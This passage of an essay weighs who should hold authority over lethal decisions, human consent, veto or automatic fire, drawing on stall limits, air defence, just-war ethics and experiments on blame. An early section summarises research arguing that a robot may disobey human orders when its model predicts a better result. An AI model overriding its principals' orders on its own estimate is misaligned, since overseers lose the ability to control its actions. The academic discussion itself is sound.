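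Switching the machine off may not prevent its errors either. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* reports that people who had worked with a biased AI kept making its errors after they lost access to it. A crew that has spent months accepting a system's labels may therefore repeat some of its mistakes in a manual check.

### When obeying every order does worse

An order differs from an alarm because a person who understands the facts may still choose an action that does not serve their own aims. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) models a human who gives orders and a robot, meaning any autonomous system, that can obey or do something else. The robot's objective is to fulfil the human's aims, but only the human knows what those aims are.

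Each action has measurable features, and the human's aims give each feature a weight. The value of an action is the sum of its features multiplied by their weights. The human usually orders a good action but sometimes makes a mistake:

probability of ordering an action ∝ exp(value of the action / β)

When β is close to zero, the human nearly always gives the best order, and when β is very large, the orders are nearly random. The robot estimates the weights from the orders it has received.

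Milli and colleagues prove that a robot which correctly updates its estimate and then picks the best action never does worse, on average, than one that always obeys. It does better unless the human always gives the best order. The robot treats the order as evidence and can still choose to obey, so it disobeys only when it expects a better result. When the human is unreliable, the robot can gain more in the long run, but it learns more slowly from the orders.

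The proof holds only if the robot has the right model of human aims. If the model leaves out something the human cares about, the robot disobeys too often and can do worse than one that always obeys. Suppose a robot can choose a slow, medium or fast route, and its model includes only speed. Someone who likes speed would pick the fast route, and someone who dislikes it would pick the slow one. Neither would pick the medium route, so the robot would refuse an order to take it, even if the human chose it to avoid a busy school. A speed limiter that stops an overtaking driver from escaping an oncoming car has a similar fault, because it takes only the speed limit into account.

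Including irrelevant features in the robot's model is much safer than leaving out relevant ones. In Milli and colleagues' simulations, irrelevant features made the robot more obedient, but it still did better than one that always obeyed. They also tested a safeguard in which the robot obeys its first ten orders and checks how many its model can explain. Unless the model can explain nearly all of them, the robot keeps obeying, because the model is probably missing something. This safeguard improved the results when features were missing and did not worsen them when none were.

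Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but should err on the side of obedience until their models are reliable. The simulated humans made random mistakes that fitted the formula, and the researchers acknowledge that real people's mistakes do not. A frightened crew's mistakes are more systematic, which gives a machine more to correct but makes it harder for the machine to infer what the crew wants.

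### Agreeing on the costs

Which arrangement comes out best can depend on what is measured. Inagaki describes a simulation he ran with Furukawa and Niwa, in which operators dealt with a burst tube in a nuclear power plant. They compared automation that waited for approval, automation that gave the operator a limited time to veto, and automation that acted and then informed the operator. The version with a veto finished the task fastest, but the version that acted without asking put the least mental load on the operator, so choosing between them requires weighing speed against workload.

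Calculating expected loss requires the same kind of decision about harm. NHTSA could weigh the benefits of its braking standard against the costs because road regulators have established ways of valuing injuries and deaths. Air defence has no agreed figure for how many friendly aircrew an army may put at risk to stop one more missile, and no agreed way to count the passengers of a neutral airliner. The formula also adds up harms without regard to who suffers or causes them. Sheridan and Parasuraman discuss criteria other than expected value, but choosing one of those also requires a judgement about what matters.

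With the error rates in the example, an official who thinks a miss is three times as bad as a false action should require the person and the machine to agree, while one who thinks it is 30 times as bad should give the machine final authority. Better data would not settle their disagreement, because it is about how much worse a miss is than a false action.

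## Which arrangement of authority suits decisions to kill

Even people who agree on every error rate and the consequences of each error may disagree about who should decide to kill. Young and colleagues' claim that hard protection suits only functions where the context does not matter is a useful starting point, but "context" covers several different problems. They mention that early versions of TCAS, which tells airliner crews how to avoid other aircraft, sometimes advised a descent over high ground. The goal of preventing a collision was not in dispute, and the system could track the other aircraft, but it took no account of the terrain.

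### Three tests for giving a machine the last word

The claim is easier to apply as three questions:

1. Do people agree that the outcome the machine is meant to prevent is bad?
2. Can a sensor measure whether that outcome is about to happen?
3. Is a false intervention tolerable?

| Outcome to prevent | Agreed to be bad? | Measurable? | False intervention tolerable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An airliner stalls | Yes | Yes, from the angle of attack, unless sensors fail together | Usually at height, not near the ground |
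| A car hits the one ahead | Yes | Partly, since radar measures distance but not a driver's plans | Usually, unless another car is close behind |
| A missile hits a ship | Yes, for everyone aboard | Mostly, from speed and course | Only if nothing carrying people looks similar |
| A commander makes an unlawful strike | Yes, but people disagree about which strikes are unlawful | Only a few signs, such as a red cross | Depends on who is in danger while the weapon is blocked |

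A stall nearly passes all three tests, which is a good argument for Airbus's limits. The accidents also fit these tests. On Qantas 72 the measurement was false, and at Bilbao the aircraft was so low that a mistaken limit was dangerous. A braking event passes the first test but only partly passes the second, so it makes sense to let the driver cancel the braking.

The right arrangement of authority over a strike depends on whether the machine's job is to fire or to prevent firing. Shooting down missiles is a measurable task, but a machine's mistakes in doing it are dangerous. A machine that blocks unlawful attacks can measure only a small part of what makes an attack unlawful, but its mistakes kill only if the blocked shot would have protected someone.

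Under the third test, it also matters who has to tolerate the mistakes. Airline passengers run a small risk from a faulty flight limit, but the same limit protects them on every flight. A warship's air defences put the passengers of a neutral airliner at risk without benefiting them.

### Distinction and proportionality

The law of war requires an attacker to make two judgements that have no equivalent in stall prevention or emergency braking. Distinction means directing attacks only at combatants and military objects, and treating a person as a civilian when in doubt. Proportionality means weighing the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage.

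Heller (2023), a legal scholar who defends autonomous weapons, writes that parts of distinction, such as identifying combatants and recognising surrender, "involve little more than object recognition". That is roughly true of a tank in a desert, but much less true of a child crouching by a road, an example from *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026), an essay by a former US Army Ranger platoon leader. The child could be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb. All four may look the same in a single image, so telling them apart depends on what happened before and what the child does next.

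Distinction is hard for machines, but the example does not support Ramos's conclusion that more data and computing power cannot close this gap. Soldiers also infer intentions from what they can see, and a machine that had watched the road all morning might have better evidence than a patrol that had just arrived.

Proportionality is a different kind of problem. Suppose that destroying a bridge would delay an armoured column by one day and would probably kill four civilians. A computer might estimate both figures better than a staff officer could. To decide, it would also need an exchange rate:

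attack only if days of delay > k × expected civilian deaths

Here k is the number of days of delay that would justify one death. No sensor can measure k, because it is a judgement about how much delay matters compared with a death. It also changes with the campaign. A day's delay could give a town time to evacuate, or be worth nothing because a ceasefire begins that night.

A human commander cannot measure k either, and two commanders may choose very different values. But a commander can choose a value for the attack at hand and has to defend it afterwards, whereas a program like Arkin's prototype would apply a value somebody chose earlier, perhaps for another campaign. The case for a person therefore holds even if people are no better at estimating.

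### Acting for the right reasons

The moral case for human consent begins with the idea that nobody should kill without a good reason. The American philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser developed this case in two arguments, and Philosophical Disquisitions' *Should We Stop Killer Robots* (2015) examines the first in detail. According to that argument, a computer can exercise moral judgement only if someone can write that judgement down as rules. Nobody can, because following any set of rules will eventually be plainly wrong, so a computer cannot exercise moral judgement.

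Philosophical Disquisitions replies that a machine could learn from a large set of example cases without anyone writing the rules. This reply has become stronger since 2015, because most advanced AI systems now learn from examples. The reply rebuts the first premise, but it doesn't settle whether a machine that imitates good judgements is making judgements itself.

The second argument is meant to hold even if the machine always makes the right choice. Most of us would be uneasy about an army that deliberately recruited sociopathic soldiers who obeyed every rule of war but did not care at all about the people they killed. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser think an autonomous weapon is objectionable in the same way, because it cannot act for a moral reason.

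*Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill* (2022) answers that real soldiers are likely to act for good reasons but don't always do so. Some kill out of hatred or revenge, whereas a machine cannot act for right or wrong reasons. On this view, motives alone would justify preferring soldiers to machines only if the army were ideal.

In an invented example from Philosophical Disquisitions, a soldier with sound moral judgement selects the wrong target 20% of the time, and a machine with no moral judgement does so 5% of the time. Preferring the soldier would mean accepting 15 more wrongful attacks in every hundred for the sake of better motives, which is very hard to defend. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser largely accept this, treating the machine's lack of moral reasons as a serious objection that a large enough reduction in mistakes could outweigh.

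Their argument is also weaker against systems that fire automatically at missiles. A captain turns on such a system to save the crew, which is a good reason to fire at everything it is supposed to shoot at. The argument is strongest against weapons that select particular people to kill.

### Dignity

Christof Heyns, a South African human rights lawyer, separated the question of whether machines could follow the law from whether they should have power over life and death at all. In *Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life*, Heyns (2017) bases his answer to the second question on human dignity. Someone facing a human attacker has at least a chance that the attacker will see them as a person and hold back. When a machine decides to kill, which Heyns called "death by algorithm", nobody considers the victim as an individual, even if the attack is lawful.

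One objection to the dignity argument is that nobody considers most victims of artillery as individuals either. Jenkins and Purves make this objection in *Robots and Respect* (2016), a reply to Sparrow, where they argue that using weapons armies already accept shows no more respect for the enemy than using autonomous ones would. Heller cites reconnaissance by fire, in which soldiers shoot at places where an enemy might be hiding without knowing who is there. Sharkey (2018) adds that people mean different things by dignity, and that the strength of the argument depends on which meaning they choose.

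Skerker, Purves and Jenkins argue in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants* that soldiers give up their right not to be attacked, but only to other human beings. A machine that kills a soldier therefore violates a right that the soldier has kept. This argument is more precise than an appeal to dignity, but it works only if the machine is the attacker. If the attacker is the officer who sent the machine, as Heller would argue, then a human being killed the soldier and did not violate that right.

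In *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, Schwarz and Renic (2025) reply to Heller that soldiers who fire at a hillside without seeing anyone still understand what it means to kill. Schwarz and Renic worry that people who supervise fast targeting systems lose this understanding. They cite Project Maven, an American programme that uses AI to find targets, and an account of users approving as many as 80 targets in an hour.

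That is one target every 45 seconds. The example counts against human consent as much as against autonomous weapons, because a person approves each target. If dignity requires somebody to think about the victim, pressing "accept" every 45 seconds barely meets that requirement.

### Would machines make fewer mistakes than frightened soldiers?

Heller objects to arguments from dignity or motive mainly because they would forbid autonomous weapons even if the weapons saved civilian lives. Arkin takes a similar view in his contribution to *The Case for Banning Killer Robots* in Communications of the ACM. He says he opposes all killing, but that scientists have a duty to look for a technical remedy because civilians die in unacceptable numbers.

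Arkin asks only that a machine behave better than the average soldier. According to *In Defense of Virtuous Autonomous Systems*, he bases his view of the average soldier mainly on a 2006 study of American troops in Iraq by the US Army's Office of the Surgeon General. The study found "staggering" numbers of war crimes that troops admitted or had seen and not reported. It also found that many troops did not know what a war crime was.

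His most convincing argument is about fear. A soldier who sees a car speeding toward a checkpoint has to decide whether to shoot before the car is close enough to kill everyone there. A robot in the soldier's place could wait, because the worst outcome of a wrong guess would be a destroyed robot.

But that advantage comes from keeping people out of danger, and an army can do that while still letting them decide whether to fire. Someone operating the robot from a safe distance has no reason to fear the car either. The argument also doesn't work for weapons that defend people. An air-defence computer doesn't feel fear, but the people it protects will die if it waits too long.

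Evidence that soldiers behave badly also doesn't show that machines would behave well. Schwarz and Renic insist on comparing people with existing weapons, which have incomplete data and unreliable software, rather than with an ideal of perfect rationality. They are right, and the comparison should be equally realistic about people. Ramos describes a mistake in Afghanistan in 2009, when radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all seemed to confirm the enemy's position. Ramos authorised the shot, the platoon fired at the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded.

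Ramos still wants a person to make such decisions, but accepts that a computer might have changed the outcome by comparing the sensor data and flagging contradictions. The incident is therefore better evidence for letting a machine interrupt a human decision than for leaving people to decide alone.

### Who is responsible when the weapon is wrong?

In 2007 Sparrow argued that it would be wrong to use a weapon if nobody could fairly be held responsible for the deaths it caused. Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, call his argument a trilemma because Sparrow considers three candidates for that responsibility and rejects each one. The programmers could not predict what the weapon would choose to do, the commander who sent it did not control that choice, and punishing the machine that made the choice would make no sense.

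Wood (2024), in *Reply to Collective Responsibility and Artificial Intelligence*, answers that someone nearly always decides to deploy the weapon, and that this person is responsible for what follows. This is persuasive for a weapon with a narrow task, because a captain who turns on automatic fire near an airway knows what could go wrong. The argument is less persuasive if the weapon does something no reasonable commander could have expected.

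Simpson and Müller think the crucial question is whether the weapon distributes risk fairly, not who is responsible. People accept bridges and medicines that occasionally kill someone through nobody's fault, provided that the makers took enough care and the risk is fair to those who bear it. That standard could permit some autonomous weapons, but it would be hard to meet in the case of the neutral airliner, whose passengers bear a risk for somebody else's benefit.

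Supporters of human consent can reply that it at least gives us someone to hold responsible, but holding that person responsible can be unfair. Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that the nearest human operator often absorbs the blame for an automated system, even if that person had little control over it. The title refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off pumps supplying the reactor with cooling water. They had no direct reading of a crucial water level and inferred it from another tank, which misleadingly stayed full. Less than two weeks later, a front-page headline blamed the accident mainly on human error. Another case is the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The car's software failed to recognise the pedestrian as a person,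 and Uber had disabled the built-in automatic braking. Within days, the local police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges.

Elish also gives a counterexample to show that operators do not always take the blame. In the 1980s, a software fault caused the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, to give several patients massive overdoses. The press blamed the computer, partly because investigators had already traced the fault by the time the story became public. Elish chose her cases to explain an idea, not to measure how often operators are blamed.

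### Experiments on blame

Awad and Levine (2020) tested whether people blame a human more than a machine when the two share control of a car. Participants read about cases in which the car kills a pedestrian. One driver controls the car while the other monitors and can take over, and each may be a human or a machine. In false interventions, the first driver is on a safe course and the second steers into the pedestrian. In missed interventions, the first driver is heading for the pedestrian and the second does nothing, so both make a mistake. Participants rated each driver's blame on a 100-point scale.

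People blamed whichever driver caused a false intervention. In the first study, making the mistake added about 64 points of blame, and whether the driver was human hardly mattered. After a missed intervention, people blamed the human more than the machine, but the size of the difference varied a lot.

| Study | Participants in the analysis | What they read | Extra blame for the human, in points |
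|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 786, recruited online | A short description | 16.9 |
| 2 | 382, recruited online | A short description | 17.5 |
| 3 | 389, recruited online | A choice between one death and five | 3.6 |
| 4 | 375, recruited online | A realistic news article | 10.7 |
| 5 | 2,000, representative of the US population | A realistic news article | 2.6 |

The first three studies combined ratings of blame with ratings of who caused the death, and the last two used blame alone. Studies 4 and 5 had the same design, so the drop from 10.7 to 2.6 is probably due to differences between their participants. The representative sample is the best guide to public opinion, and it shows a real but small effect. People gave the human and the machine each about two-thirds of the maximum blame.

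A human's presence also reduced the blame on the machine. In the first study, a machine that drove into the pedestrian received a blame score of 68 if another machine was supervising and 57 if a human was. This fits Elish's idea well. Awad and Levine worry that juries will therefore be too lenient with carmakers, and suggest that governments may need to set safety standards directly.

They expect that similar patterns may appear in other fields, including the military, but they tested only cars. Their fitted model for the first study predicts a score of about 85 for a human supervisor who wrongly takes over and about 76 for one who wrongly does nothing. An air-defence operator who halts a correct shot has wrongly taken over, and one who fails to halt a wrong shot has wrongly done nothing. If the pattern carries over to weapons, an operator who holds a veto and mainly wants to avoid blame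 would have a reason to let the weapon fire.

These points restrict the argument from responsibility without defeating it. A person who consents to firing can fairly be held responsible only if they were really able to refuse. Otherwise a fair inquiry would have to examine the people who chose the firing criteria, designed the display and decided how many crews to train.

### Four cases

The arguments support different arrangements because they apply to some killings better than others. The table compares four arrangements in four cases. Fully automatic fire means nobody can stop the weapon once it is on.

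| Case | Human consent | Human veto | Machine veto | Fully automatic fire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A missile nearing a ship | Too slow against fast or massed missiles | Best fit | A wrong block could cost the ship | Gains almost no time and loses the last check |
| An unidentified aircraft | Needed, though crews can misread good data | Fires if the crew hesitates | Useful as a second check | Worst fit |
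| A named person on a target list | Needed, shortly before the attack | Treats silence as approval | Useful against mistaken identity | Worst fit |
| A commander about to strike a marked hospital | The commander has already consented | Helps only if someone else can use it | Best fit | Removes anyone who might notice the mistake |

A fast missile may leave a crew only a few seconds to decide. The target is an object, so arguments about dignity and motive apply only if the system has mistaken something else for a missile. *A case for “killer robots”* quotes Burri, who argues that a weapon needs no sophisticated morality if a conscientious commander uses it only where simple conditions are enough to make an attack permissible. A fast, low object heading straight for a warship comes close to meeting such conditions. A human veto can save a returning helicopter if the crew has time to use it,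 and does no harm if they don't. The more important decision is when to turn on the automatic mode, and for how long.

An unidentified aircraft may have hundreds of people aboard, and there are usually minutes to decide, so a person should have to approve the shot. After the Vincennes shootdown, adding a machine veto would also be sensible. If the computer's data showed the aircraft climbing along a civilian route, the computer could block the weapon from firing until a second officer had looked at the display.

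Waiting is dangerous if the aircraft is about to attack, but automatic missile defence reduces the danger, because a ship that can shoot down the aircraft's missiles does not have to fire first. Allowing automatic fire at missiles therefore makes it easier to require human consent before firing at aircraft. This works only as well as the missile defence does, and a captain who doubts the defence will want to shoot earlier.

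A drone that searches a city for someone on a target list in one respect involves more human judgement than artillery fire, because officials have judged that this particular person is a lawful target. But that decision may be weeks old. The person may have surrendered since then, or may be sitting with their children, and the drone may have found someone else. If its face recognition wrongly matches one stranger in 100,000 and it scans a million people, it will produce about ten false matches for one real target.

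Decisions to kill rarely have to be made in seconds, so the usual argument for automation does not usually apply. A person should have to confirm the target's identity, check who is nearby and approve the attack shortly before it happens. Giving a supervisor only the power to veto an attack would be a poor substitute, because a supervisor who was busy with another screen would in effect have approved a killing. Approval also means little if the approver has to get through a list of 80 names within an hour.

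**The marked hospital.** Here the danger is the commander, who has already consented to the strike, so requiring human consent does nothing. Galliott and Scholz's weapon would not help either if the planners already knew about the marking. A veto closer to Arkin's, which blocks any strike on a listed hospital until two people override it, would at least force someone else to consider the order.

The few minutes that a veto adds before a lawful attack on a hospital will seldom matter, because the commander should already have waited. A hospital loses its protection only if someone uses it to commit acts harmful to the enemy, and normally only after a warning has gone unheeded for a reasonable time. Troops under fire from the building are an exception, because they may have no time for a warning or a second signature. Their situation is a reason to add an override to the veto rather than leave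 the veto out.

### Where the positions agree and where they split

Critics and defenders of autonomous weapons agree on more than is apparent from the public argument. Ramos, who wants people to make the decisions in ground combat, accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude, on the open ocean and in structured airspace. Sparrow's *Robots and Respect* concedes that the ethical case for autonomous targeting in some restricted settings is stronger than critics usually admit, though he still finds something wrong with such targeting. The Blog of the APA's *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022) defends supervised weapons that a person can disengage. Of the four arrangements, the one in which nobody can stop the weapon from firing has the fewest defenders.

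A machine that can only veto a strike avoids most of the moral objections, because a person still makes every decision to kill. That person acts for a reason, considers the victim and bears the responsibility. The remaining objections are practical, so people who otherwise disagree could support trials of such a veto on planned strikes.

They disagree about how much good results can justify. Heller thinks a large enough reduction in civilian deaths would justify using autonomous weapons. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser would give such a reduction heavy weight but would want it to be large. Schwarz and Renic doubt that armies will achieve it, and would object even if armies did, because they regard autonomous machines as an intrinsically evil means of killing. Lower error rates could therefore bring the first two positions together but would not remove Schwarz and Renic's objection.

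The other disagreement is over whether the ground war is a temporary exception. Ramos thinks the limits of AI there are structural, which would make the line between the ship and the city street permanent. If the limits come only from sensors and training data, armies will keep asking to move the line, and each request will look like a small extension of what they already do.
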